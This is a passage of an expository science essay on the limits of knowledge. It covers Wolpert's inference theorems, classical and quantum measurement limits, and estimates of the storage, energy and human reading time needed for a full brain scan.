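The general proof has the same form. If Bob and Alice can each infer the other's conclusion, Bob has a setup that guarantees Y_Bob = Y_Alice, and Alice has one that guarantees Y_Alice = −Y_Bob. Since their setups are independent, some history contains both, and in that history Y_Bob = −Y_Bob, which is impossible.

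The theorem fails if the setups are linked. Wolpert shows that three devices can infer each other in a circle even when each pair is independent. Suppose Bob infers Alice, Alice infers Carol and Carol infers Bob. Each has one setup in which their answer matches the next person's and another in which it differs. The number of differences around the circle must be even, because an odd number would make an answer the opposite of itself. The arrangement is therefore possible if Bob and Alice can have any combination of setups but Carol's depends on theirs.

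Both theorems are about guaranteed correctness. Wolpert calls the second "barely true" if devices may sometimes be wrong, because Bob and Alice can then infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, as long as the combinations of setups that cause errors are rare enough.

A substantial limit returns if their setups are statistically independent, so that knowing Bob's gives no clue to Alice's. On Wolpert's scale, an accuracy of 1 means always being right and 0 means doing no better than guessing. If Bob and Alice each have two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. They could both reach 1/2, for example, if each always answered one of the two questions about the other person correctly and guessed on the second.

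Bob and Alice may not even be able to ask everything about each other. If Alice has ten possible questions, each answered yes or no, there are twenty combinations of question and answer, and Bob needs at least twenty questions to ask about them all. But Bob's twenty questions make forty combinations, which Alice's ten questions can't cover. Wolpert proves that two devices with finitely many questions can never both cover all the combinations the other might produce. This limit does come from a shortage of questions, so the proof doesn't apply to devices with infinitely many.

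So no device can infer every fact about a world that contains it. Wolpert also considers a less ambitious kind of universal device, which only has to weakly infer every fact on a chosen list and emulate every other device on it. To emulate a device, it must be able to put that device in any setup while correctly answering questions about that device's conclusion. No two devices can emulate each other, whether or not their setups are independent, so at most one device can be universal for any list. Wolpert jokingly calls this part of a "monotheism theorem". If a machine counts as a separate device at each moment, it could be universal at only one moment.

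### How much the theorems rule out

Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was sceptical. He said the constraint of being part of the universe you are predicting "always seemed pretty obvious", and doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. Wolpert himself describes some of the proofs as almost trivial and considers their implications the interesting part. He has also written that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want a device to infer particular things rather than everything.

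The magazine also reports that there are some quantities that no device inside the universe can infer. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which gives a different unanswerable question for each device. Wolpert proves that for any function of the history, some device can infer it.

The theorem guarantees only that a device will fail to infer one yes-or-no fact, though a device with few setups will fail on more. In the table, the device can infer whether the history is c, because that is the same as whether the sky is clear. It can't infer whether the history is a, because that is the same as whether its own conclusion is yes. It can't infer whether the history is b either, since it wrongly concludes yes in a and no in b.

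Suppose the device had a third setup, so that a, b and c each had their own. It could then infer whether the history was b, but still not whether it was a. In general, a device with a separate setup for every possible history can infer every yes-or-no fact except its own conclusion and that conclusion's negation. Such a device would hardly be finding anything out, because its setup would already determine everything that happened. But it separates the two kinds of limit, since more setups can remove every gap in what a device can infer about yes-or-no facts except this one.

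Wolpert's definition is also generous. A device gets credit even if it is right by accident, has no information about which question it is answering, or makes two mistakes that cancel out. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails this easy test would fail any stricter one.

However, it makes the positive results weaker. To show that any given fact can be inferred by some device, Wolpert uses a device whose conclusion is "no" in every relevant setup. For each question, there is a setup that occurs only in histories where "no" is the right answer, so the device counts as inferring the fact without examining anything.

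The theorems therefore settle very little about what the neuroscientist can learn about the man whose brain is stored on her disks. Neither prevents her from finding out whether he speaks Portuguese, since that doesn't depend on what she concludes. She could even infer every answer he gives, provided he isn't also inferring hers from an independent setup. But the theorems don't guarantee that she will succeed, because the devices in Wolpert's positive proof needn't detect anything.

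Her prediction can fail if the man sees it. Suppose a screen shows him whether she expects him to raise his left hand. He can decide to do the opposite of whatever it shows, so no prediction she displays would be correct. She can avoid this by hiding the screen until he has acted. If she were predicting her own next movement from a scan of her own brain, she could not hide the prediction from herself.

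## What an observer can learn by measuring a separate system

So far we have assumed that the neuroscientist already has the scan on her disks. Making the scan requires equipment to interact with the man's brain, and an interaction can change both the equipment and the brain. Even if she has enough storage for the scan, she might be unable to get it without disturbing the brain she wanted to measure.

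Measuring a system can disturb it, which classical physics usually treats as a minor problem. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly, but anyone who knows the thermometer's initial temperature can calculate by how much and correct the reading. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) point out in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* that physicists normally assume such corrections are always possible. They tested this assumption by modelling an observer made of the same kind of particles as the system it measures, and extended the model in August 2026.

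### Particles that measure particles

In the model, the system under study consists of n classical particles that follow deterministic laws. Its full state is given by 2n numbers, a position and a momentum for each particle. What the observer can learn depends on its record, what it knows about its apparatus beforehand, and whether it is asking about the past or the future. The record can again be the observer's whole state or only half of it, usually the positions of its particles, which work like needles on dials.

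Gonda and colleagues call the apparatus's condition before the measurement its ready state. The observer may know nothing about this state, know half of it, or know it exactly. An observer who knows half of it might know that every needle starts at zero but not know the needles' momentum.

The observer may want to know the state of the particles before or after the interaction. It can try to learn both at once by making a repeatable measurement, one that would give the same result if a second observer made it again straight away.

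"Half" here means n of the 2n independent numbers that describe a system of n particles. Coupling a needle to a particle's position changes that particle's momentum, and coupling one to its momentum changes its position. Physicists express this with the Poisson bracket, which is 1 for the position and momentum of the same particle and 0 for the position of one particle and the momentum of another. Quantities are compatible if the bracket of every pair is 0, and at most n of the 2n numbers can be compatible.

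### A particle with nine states

The smallest useful example is a particle with three possible positions and three possible momenta, each numbered 0, 1 and 2, so it has nine states. The arithmetic wraps round, so 2 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 2 = 2.

Let the particle have position q and momentum p, and let needle A have position Q and momentum P. One of the interactions that the model allows changes them as follows:

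- Q becomes Q + q
- p becomes p − P
- q and P stay the same

Suppose the particle is at position 2 with momentum 1. The observer knows that the needle starts at 0 but doesn't know its momentum, which is 2. After the interaction the needle points to 2, so the observer knows that the particle was at position 2 and still is. A second measurement would give the same result. But the particle's momentum has changed from 1 to 2, and the observer knows neither value. The observer's record has narrowed the particle's possible states from nine to three.

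The observer might then try to measure the particle's momentum with needle B, which moves by the particle's momentum and shifts the particle's position by the needle's own momentum. Suppose needle B starts at 0 with momentum 1, which the observer again doesn't know. The needle ends up pointing to 2, and the particle moves from position 2 to position 0. An observer that can read only where the needles point now knows the particle's original position and current momentum, but not its original momentum or current position.

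An observer whose record is its whole state can also read the needles' momenta, 2 and 1, and learn from them how large the kicks were. Adding needle A's momentum gives the particle's original momentum, 2 + 2 = 1, and adding needle B's gives its present position, 2 + 1 = 0. The observer now knows the particle's full state both before and after the measurement. The measurement still isn't repeatable, because a second observer would find the particle at position 0 with momentum 2, whereas it began at position 2 with momentum 1.

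If the observer knows that both needles start with position 0 and momentum 0, there are no kicks. Needle A ends at 2, needle B ends at 1, and the particle is unchanged. The observer learns everything about the particle from the needles' positions alone, and repeating the measurement gives the same result.

In the worst case, the observer knows nothing about its apparatus. The particle and one needle have 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Because the laws are reversible, any interaction between the two only rearranges those states, and every record can still occur with every state of the particle. The observer therefore learns nothing from the record about the particle's present state. It can still learn the particle's past state by swapping that state with the needle's.

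### The results

Gonda and colleagues worked out what the observer can learn in each case, for any number of particles. An observer whose record never varies learns nothing. The table shows what the observer can learn in the other eighteen combinations.

| Known about the apparatus beforehand | Record | State before | State after | Both, repeatably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
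| Nothing | Whole | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Whole | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Everything | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Everything | Whole | Everything | Everything | Everything |

For any given system, some observer can learn its full state, though that observer may have to be large. An observer that stores information only in the positions of its particles needs at least twice as many particles as the system, because those positions have to encode both the positions and the momenta of the system's particles.

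The past is easier to learn than the future because information about the past has to exist in only one place. After a swap, only the observer has the particle's old state. To know the particle's present state, the observer needs a record that matches it, so the same information must exist in two places at once.

The fourth row contains what the paper presents as arguably its most important result. An observer that knows only half of its apparatus's starting state can learn only half of the system's variables repeatably, even if its record is its entire state. In the example with two needles, such an observer knew the particle's present state completely, but it couldn't learn that state without changing it. It also couldn't return the particle to its original state afterwards and keep the full record, because the whole procedure would then be a repeatable measurement of every variable, which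 the theorem rules out.

The limit of one half resembles the knowledge-balance principle, which the physicist Robert Spekkens proposed in 2004. Under this principle, an observer that knows as much as possible about a system knows exactly half of what there is to know about its state. For example, an observer that has read the position of the nine-state particle knows one of two three-way facts but not the other. Spekkens postulated this principle for a classical toy theory and found that many effects usually considered quantum followed from it. Fankhauser and colleagues derived the same restriction from the way their particles interact.

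Their derivation assumed both a half record and a half-known apparatus. The 2026 results separate these assumptions and show that the one about the apparatus matters more. If the apparatus is known exactly, there is no limit for either kind of record. For repeatable measurements, the record makes no difference.

### Where the starting information comes from

No process in the model can turn an apparatus in an unknown state into one in a known state. In 2024 the authors suggested that an observer could look at its own needle and go ahead with the measurement only if the needle pointed to zero. They have since withdrawn this suggestion, because checking the needle and acting on the result would also be a physical process, which the model's laws may not allow. The information about the apparatus's state has to come from outside the model. As possible sources, the authors mention the unusually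 orderly state in which the universe may have begun, and sunlight, a reliable supply for living things.

Exact knowledge of a measuring device's starting state is also an idealisation. In *The thermodynamic trilemma of efficient measurements*, Mohammady and Buscemi (2025) take the third law of thermodynamics to require that a quantum measuring device start in a state that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. If so, a device's needle could be very likely to start at rest at zero, but not certain to.

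An observer also needs to know what it is measuring. Fields (2018), in *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?*, cites Edward Moore's 1956 theorem that no finite series of observations of a machine's outputs can establish which machine it is. A box that has printed a million zeros might print zeros forever, or it might be built to print a one next. Fields concludes that real observers must already have information that lets them identify the system, whereas observers in the toy model are given this information from the start.

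The model also assumes linear dynamics, which suit free particles and ideal springs but describe planets and molecules only approximately, when fluctuations are small. It deals with one observer at a time. It has no account of agency, so it does not represent an observer choosing which measurement to make.

Work on copying in classical mechanics also covers nonlinear laws. Fenyes (2010), in *Limitations on Cloning in Classical Mechanics*, proved that a machine for copying a system's state must have at least as many independent variables as the system, not counting the blank that becomes the copy. *A Physical Perspective on Classical Cloning* (2018) showed that such a machine can copy the systems physicists normally deal with, which have positions and matching momenta. According to *Phase spaces that cannot be cloned in classical mechanics* (2023), some more exotic systems can't be copied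 even approximately. These results give little reason to think that a brain made of classical particles would be impossible to copy in principle.

### Why one copy of a quantum state is not enough

In quantum mechanics, even a perfectly prepared apparatus cannot read everything about a system's state. A quantum bit, or qubit, has the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement yields one bit and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so measuring it again reveals nothing more about α and β.

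An experimenter cannot copy the qubit and measure the copies, because the no-cloning theorem rules out any physical process that takes a qubit in an arbitrary unknown state and produces two qubits in that state. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) gives a short proof based on the linearity of quantum evolution.

Suppose a machine correctly copies a qubit that is definitely 0 or definitely 1 onto a blank, so that |0⟩|0⟩ stays as it is and |1⟩|0⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Linearity then fixes what it does to every other state:

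(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ → α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two genuine copies would instead have the state

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two results match only if αβ = 0, which means the qubit was definitely 0 or definitely 1 to begin with. The word "arbitrary" is essential because someone who knows how the first qubit was prepared can prepare another the same way.

The ban on copying an unknown qubit state and the impossibility of identifying that state from a single qubit imply each other. If an experimenter could identify the state, she could prepare as many copies as she liked. Conversely, if she could copy it, she could measure 10,000 copies and learn |α|² to within about half a percentage point, then measure further copies in other ways to learn the rest. Physicists call this procedure state tomography.

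Tomography quickly becomes impractical as systems grow. A general state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and even a rough description of them takes on the order of 2ⁿ bits. Each copy can yield at most n bits, so the experimenter needs at least about 2ⁿ/n copies. That is about 36 million copies for 30 qubits and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300, while the neuroscientist has only one copy of the man's brain.

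### Moving a state without learning it

An unknown quantum state can be moved, although nobody can copy it. The simplest way is a swap, which exchanges the states of two qubits. Another is quantum teleportation, which Charles Bennett and colleagues discovered in 1993.

Suppose Alice has a qubit in an unknown state, and she and Bob share a pair of entangled qubits, whose joint state contains correlations that neither qubit's own state describes. Alice makes a joint measurement on the unknown qubit and her half of the pair. The measurement has four possible results, so she can send Bob the outcome in two ordinary bits. Bob uses the message to choose one of four standard operations to perform on his half of the pair, which ends up in the state that Alice's unknown qubit had originally.

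Alice's measurement destroys the original state, so there is never a second copy. She also learns nothing about α or β from it, because all four results are equally likely whatever the state was. Bob learns nothing about them either, even though his qubit will behave in every later experiment exactly as Alice's would have.

Bob's hardware is therefore in that state, but Bob doesn't know what the state is, because he has no record from which he could recover a description.

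In the classical model, when an observer swaps states with a particle, the particle's old position and momentum end up inside the observer. If the observer's record consists of positions, it knows only half of what it has taken in, whereas if its record is its whole state, the same swap counts as complete knowledge of the particle's past. The interaction is the same in both cases, but the theorist treats a different amount of the observer's own state as information available to it.

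### Whether brains contain anything uncopyable

It isn't clear that any of this matters for brains. In 1932 Niels Bohr suggested that it might, because he thought that tracing the part played by every atom in an animal's organs would kill the animal. Aaronson asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a brain without destroying it. He treats this as an open scientific question and argues that known physics is compatible with either answer.

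Aaronson argues that only an obstacle in the laws of physics could rule out copying a brain. A common objection is that brains are too wet, warm and complicated for anyone ever to copy, whatever quantum mechanics says, but he replies that people can always answer a practical obstacle by imagining better technology, such as swarms of scanning nanorobots. He finds no good candidate for a physical obstacle in classical physics. He rejects Spekkens's toy theory as a candidate because it relies on "magic boxes" that nobody has reason to think could exist. The later work replaces these boxes with ordinary interactions between particles, but its limits on what an observer can learn disappear when the observer knows its own apparatus exactly.

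He himself suggests that some quantum states may have survived from the early universe without leaving a trace in any larger object that an outsider could have measured instead. He calls qubits in such states freebits. A photon carrying one might reach the brain and disturb a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that control when a nerve cell fires. The channel could then open and make the cell fire, and the brain's sensitivity to small changes could amplify the effect. A scanner couldn't have read the photon's state in advance without disturbing it, so nobody could have predicted the outcome, or even given it a reliable probability.

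Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is coherent and testable. It requires the amplification to be reasonably fast, since a photon that took days to affect a decision would matter much less than one that took seconds. The photon must also have no other large-scale effects, or a predictor could learn about it from those. The picture also needs a source of freebits. The faint radiation left over from the early universe is an obvious candidate, but then a person deep in a mine would be predictable for as long as they were shielded from it.

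The neuroscientists he quotes don't settle the matter. Christof Koch said it was unknown how much of the randomness seen in nerve cells comes from quantum effects and how much from ordinary thermal motion. Haim Sompolinsky doubted that microscopic fluctuations play any role in thinking but wrote that quantum indeterminism in the brain could not be ruled out.

The best-known argument for treating the brain as classical comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), he estimated that a quantum superposition in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds before contact with its surroundings destroyed it. The brain processes he compared this with take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. He concluded that the parts of the brain's state that matter for thought are classical, which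 would make copying them an engineering problem.

Tegmark's figures are a serious problem for theories in which the brain sustains quantum states and computes with them. They are less of a problem for Aaronson's argument, which requires only that a single microscopic event affect what a very sensitive classical system does, even if no superposition lasts.

But even if Aaronson were right, it wouldn't affect most of what the neuroscientist wants to know. The man has kept his Portuguese for decades in a warm brain whose molecules constantly jostle one another, so whatever stores it can't depend on details that one stray photon would upset. A copy of his brain that missed all the freebits should still speak Portuguese, but it might fail to predict which of two evenly balanced choices he will make this afternoon.

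Digital computers avoid the problem by design. Engineers represent each bit by a physical quantity such as a voltage, and count one wide range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Small disturbances leave the bit unchanged, and the circuits keep pushing the voltage back towards the middle of its range. A computer can also erase memory before copying into it, which uses a little energy and puts the memory in a known ready state. Someone can therefore pause a neural network, copy all its weights and activations exactly, and resume it without affecting what it computes.

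Aaronson thinks this could justify treating programs and people differently, whether or not programs are conscious. Deleting a backed-up program seems to him no worse than damaging property, while destroying a mind that can't be copied removes it for good. He says that even a program that could pass for human in conversation would look "crude and automaton-like" to somebody who could read, trace and copy its code.

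## Storing and reading a full scan of a brain

Known physics may well allow the neuroscientist to get her scan, but she would then need a way to store and read it. How hard that is depends on how much detail she wants.

### The size of the state at each level

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count about 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain and allow 5 bits for the strength of each. The table starts from that estimate and adds detail with each row.

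| Level of description | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of every synapse | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 60 terabytes |
| Connectome, with the strength of every synapse and the cells it joins | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes |
| Kind of every protein, and its position to within 10 nanometres | 5 × 10²² | 6 zettabytes |
| Exact state of every molecule | 6 × 10²⁶ | 75,000 zettabytes |
| Bekenstein bound | 2.6 × 10⁴² | 3 × 10²⁰ zettabytes |

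A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. All the sizes are rough. Some counts of synapses are ten times higher, which would make the sizes in the first two rows about ten times larger.

Naming one of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells takes 37 bits. If the connectome is stored as a list that goes through the cells in order, each entry has to name only the cell on the far side of a synapse, so it takes 37 + 5 = 42 bits.

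Cells contain roughly three million proteins per cubic micrometre, or about three in every cube 10 nanometres wide. A brain of 1.26 litres therefore has nearly 4 × 10²¹ proteins. There are about 20,000 kinds of protein, so identifying each protein's kind takes about 14 bits.

The estimate for molecules comes from entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a substance could be in at a given temperature and pressure. The brain is mostly water, and 1.5 kilograms of water at body temperature has an entropy of about 6 × 10²⁶ bits, or about four bits per atom.

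Continuous quantities would allow unlimited further detail, but the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that any object of limited size and energy contains only a finite amount of information. He asked what would happen if an object fell into a black hole. If the object had too much entropy for its size and energy, the total entropy of the universe would go down, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. His bound is

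I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where I is the information in bits, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is the object's total energy, c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Since E = mc², an object of mass m has

I ≤ 2πcmR / (ħ ln 2) ≈ 2.58 × 10⁴³ × m × R,

with m in kilograms and R in metres. A brain of 1.5 kilograms and radius 6.7 centimetres gives 2.58 × 10⁴³ × 1.5 × 0.067, or about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

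No brain comes near this limit, which is about four million billion times the estimate for every molecule. Most of the energy in the formula is the energy of the brain's mass, which plays no part in thinking. But the limit does mean that a brain has a finite number of distinguishable states, so the counting argument applies however much detail the neuroscientist asks for.

### Scans that exist

Scans take up far more space than the connectomes researchers extract from them. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of brain that surgeons removed while operating on a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. The team cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, and photographed them with an electron microscope. The sample was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of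 a brain, but the images took up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). They show about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the way all its neurons are firing. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes MICrONS, a project that attempted roughly this in a mouse. Five electron microscopes took about six months to produce 2 petabytes of images, in which software found 524 million synapses.

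Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald, Philipp Schlegel and their colleagues published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million synapses. Another team published the wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord in 2025. The images of the female's brain take up about 106 terabytes, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome*.

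Zanichelli and colleagues expect images of a whole mouse brain to take up about one exabyte (a thousand petabytes), and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. An earlier review, *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, gives about 2 zettabytes for a human brain, not counting electrical or chemical data. Scaling up the human sample to a whole brain gives about 1.7 zettabytes.

These projections agree fairly well because they assume similar resolutions. A coarser scan produces much less data. *Synchrotron Radiation‐Based Tomography of an Entire Mouse Brain with Sub‐Micron Voxels* describes a scan of a whole mouse brain that takes up only terabytes, with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 0.65 micrometres wide. Voxels 10 nanometres wide are 65 times narrower, so the same brain would contain 65³, or about 275,000, times as many.

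At 30 terabytes per disk, the neuroscientist would need between 67 and 93 million disks to store images of a human brain. The best compression methods shrink such images by up to 128 times, so she could need fewer than a million. Compression that strong almost certainly discards some of the image, so the stored copy would already be a coarse-graining.

Taking the images would be a bigger problem than storing them. At the rate of the mouse project, five microscopes would need about 630,000 years to image a human brain. By the review's estimate, mapping every synapse with the techniques of its time would have taken about ten million years. More microscopes and the faster methods that several groups are developing would shorten these times.

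### Images, wiring and activity

Software has to trace each cell from slice to slice to find what it connects to. At 50 bytes per synapse, the resulting list of all 524 million synapses in the mouse sample would take up 26 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The images are more than 75,000 times larger.

The list also contains mistakes. Bae and colleagues checked the software against 8,611 synapses that people had identified by eye. They estimated that 96% of the synapses it detected were real and that it found 89% of the real ones. If so, the full list includes about 20 million false synapses and lacks about 60 million real ones, and nobody knows which they are. The list is therefore not a full record of even the wiring.

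Tracing errors take longer to fix. The software sometimes splits one cell into pieces or joins two cells. Shapson-Coe and colleagues fully corrected 104 neurons, making about 760 edits to each in the version of the data they used. A full-time proofreader on the mouse project makes 400 to 600 edits a week when extending axons, the long fibres that carry a cell's signals. At that pace, one person would need about 500 years to correct the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors, so correcting a whole cubic millimetre has become affordable.

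Even a perfect connectome would not show what a brain was doing at a given moment. Researchers can map a brain's synapses only after death, because they have to preserve and slice the tissue, but they can record its activity only while the animal is alive. In the mouse project, researchers first recorded about 76,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched films, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. They then preserved the brain and imaged the same tissue. The recordings took 14 sessions over a week, so even for that cubic millimetre, the researchers have no record of every neuron at one moment.

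Nobody has yet recorded every spike (the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal) from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the roundworm, but they are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

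The main limit on these recordings is getting the signals out of a living brain, not storing them. One bit for each of a human brain's 86 billion neurons, to record whether it is firing, comes to about 11 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. If every neuron did the same, a continuous record would need about 100 gigabytes a second, which a large data centre could handle. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep complete recordings of mammalian brains out of reach for the foreseeable future. No existing method could give the neuroscientist her scan of a living brain at noon.

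### The energy needed to store a state

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

In principle, copying a scan onto a blank disk could avoid this energy use, but someone must first blank the disk, just as someone must put a measuring device into a known ready state. Fields (2018), in *Some Consequences of the Thermodynamic Cost of System Identification*, applies the same minimum to an observer, who must expend at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit recorded irreversibly.

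For the connectome in the table, the minimum energy is about 12 millionths of a joule. For 2 zettabytes of images it is 46 joules, about what a 60-watt bulb uses in three-quarters of a second. A real disk that draws 10 watts and writes 250 megabytes a second uses over a trillion times the minimum per bit. Writing all the images to such disks would take about 22 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply a couple of thousand American homes for a year. Engineers could reduce that figure a great deal before reaching the physical minimum.

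Physical limits would prevent anyone from storing a brain scan that came near the Bekenstein bound. Erasing 2.6 × 10⁴² bits at room temperature would take at least 7.5 × 10²¹ joules, more than ten years of the world's energy use. But erasing a record of the exact state of every molecule would take a minimum of only about 1.7 million joules, roughly the energy in a small meal. So energy doesn't rule out storing a brain at any level of detail that neuroscientists have proposed.

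### How much a person can take in

The psychologist Thomas Landauer based his 1986 estimate of human memory on how well people did on tests after reading text, looking at pictures and listening to music. They seemed to retain about two bits a second, whatever the material. Allowing for forgetting, he estimated that a person retains about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime.

That estimate covers only what such tests detect, so it leaves out much of what people learn but cannot report, such as how to ride a bicycle. It also depends on how the tester counts, because recognising a picture among a few alternatives takes less information than drawing it from memory.

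Zheng and Meister reached a similarly low figure by measuring how fast people act. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. Memory champions learn the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits a second and strings of binary digits at about 5.

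These rates count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the choice of key counts as information, but slight differences in pressure on the same key don't. The rate also depends on the units researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second when measured in sounds and about 13 when measured in words. *Vision* (2025) estimates that people can recognise about 40 bits a second by sight, out of roughly a megabyte a second leaving the retina. Ten bits a second is therefore a rough figure, and the rate for some tasks is several times higher.

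A more serious criticism is that the tasks leave out unconscious signals. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. It therefore still applies to the neuroscientist trying to learn the scan, because she won't learn it through unconscious reflexes.

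Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain stores a lot of information that people never consciously notice. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. If lines normally appear at every angle and the kittens saw only a 40-degree range out of 180, their brains had to learn about two bits, since log₂(180/40) is about 2. This shows that a large physical change can come from little information, but one example can't rule out larger amounts elsewhere.

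At 10 bits a second, with no breaks, reading the 1.4 petabytes of images from the cubic millimetre of human cortex would take

1.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8 / 10 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds,

or about 35 million years. At 50 bits a second it would still take 7 million. The images of a whole brain would take about 50 trillion years. A complete human connectome would take 13 million years, even though it leaves out most of what is in the images.

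A person could read and remember the wiring of some smaller brains. The roundworm's 300 nerve cells have about 7,000 synapses between them. Naming the cell on the far side of each synapse takes 9 bits, so the wiring comes to about 63,000 bits, which a person could read in under two hours. The fruit fly has 50 million synapses, which need 17 bits each, for a total of about 850 million bits. Reading them would take nearly three years without sleep, and remembering them would use up almost all of the memory capacity that Landauer estimated.

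The neuroscientist couldn't replace the scan by questioning the man. Even if the man somehow knew the strengths of his synapses, he would need about 1.6 million years to specify them at 10 bits a second. Similarly, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but the diary contains far too little information to identify the state of the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent a plausible answer.

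Perhaps she doesn't need the full state, because most of it may have nothing to do with what the man has learned. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at the speed of a card-memory champion, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The strengths of his synapses hold about ten thousand times more information than these two combined.

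But this doesn't mean that anyone could compress the full state of his synapses to 5 gigabytes. Chance also affects how a brain grows, and the results are part of its state, though they come from neither his genes nor his senses. What he has learned might fit on a memory stick, but nobody knows how to separate it from the rest of the brain's state.

### Reading once, comparing pairs and searching combinations

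A computer can read the scan for her, since it isn't limited to 10 bits a second. A thousand machines that each read a gigabyte a second could go through the 1.4 petabytes in 23 minutes, and twice as much data would take them twice as long. That is fast enough to answer any question that needs only one pass through the data, such as how many synapses the sample contains.

Other questions require the computer to compare every item with every other. It might have to do this to find which synapses in the sample most resemble one another. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n synapses, so 150 million synapses form about 10¹⁶ pairs. The same thousand machines, each making a billion comparisons a second, would need about three hours. The 10¹⁴ synapses of a whole brain form 5 × 10²⁷ pairs. A supercomputer making 10¹⁸ comparisons a second would take about 160 years to compare them all, although it could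 count the synapses in a fraction of a millisecond.

Searching every combination of cells takes far longer. Suppose the neuroscientist wants to know which cells together produce some effect, and any combination could be responsible. A group of n cells has 2ⁿ subsets, so each extra cell doubles the work. The supercomputer could test every subset of 60 cells in about a second, but it would need about 640,000 years for the 104 neurons that Shapson-Coe and colleagues fully corrected.

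Researchers rarely have to search like this, because they can use the layout of the tissue to rule out most pairs, or assume that only nearby cells work together. These shortcuts require some knowledge of how the brain works, which more storage doesn't provide. A full record can therefore contain the answer to a question even if no computer can find it.

### Whether disks and computers are part of the observer

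Scientists rarely keep everything they know in their heads, so it may seem unfair to limit the neuroscientist to 10 bits a second when her disks and computers could count as part of her.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the case that an external record can count as part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he learns. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, provided that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. He also wrote each entry himself because he had accepted it as true.

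The scan meets some of these conditions. The neuroscientist can look up any part of it quickly, because the address of any one of the 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bits in its 1.4 petabytes is only 54 bits long, and she can enter that in about five seconds. But unlike Otto, she has never seen most of its contents, and would not understand them if she did. If she read for eight hours every working day over a 40-year career, she would take in about one in four million of the bits from that single cubic millimetre.

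A faster connection to the computer might not help. Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, exists to solve the "bandwidth problem" between people and machines. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, because they think the limit is set by cognition rather than by the fingers. If they are right, a neuroscientist with an implant would still have to choose which small part of the scan to look at.

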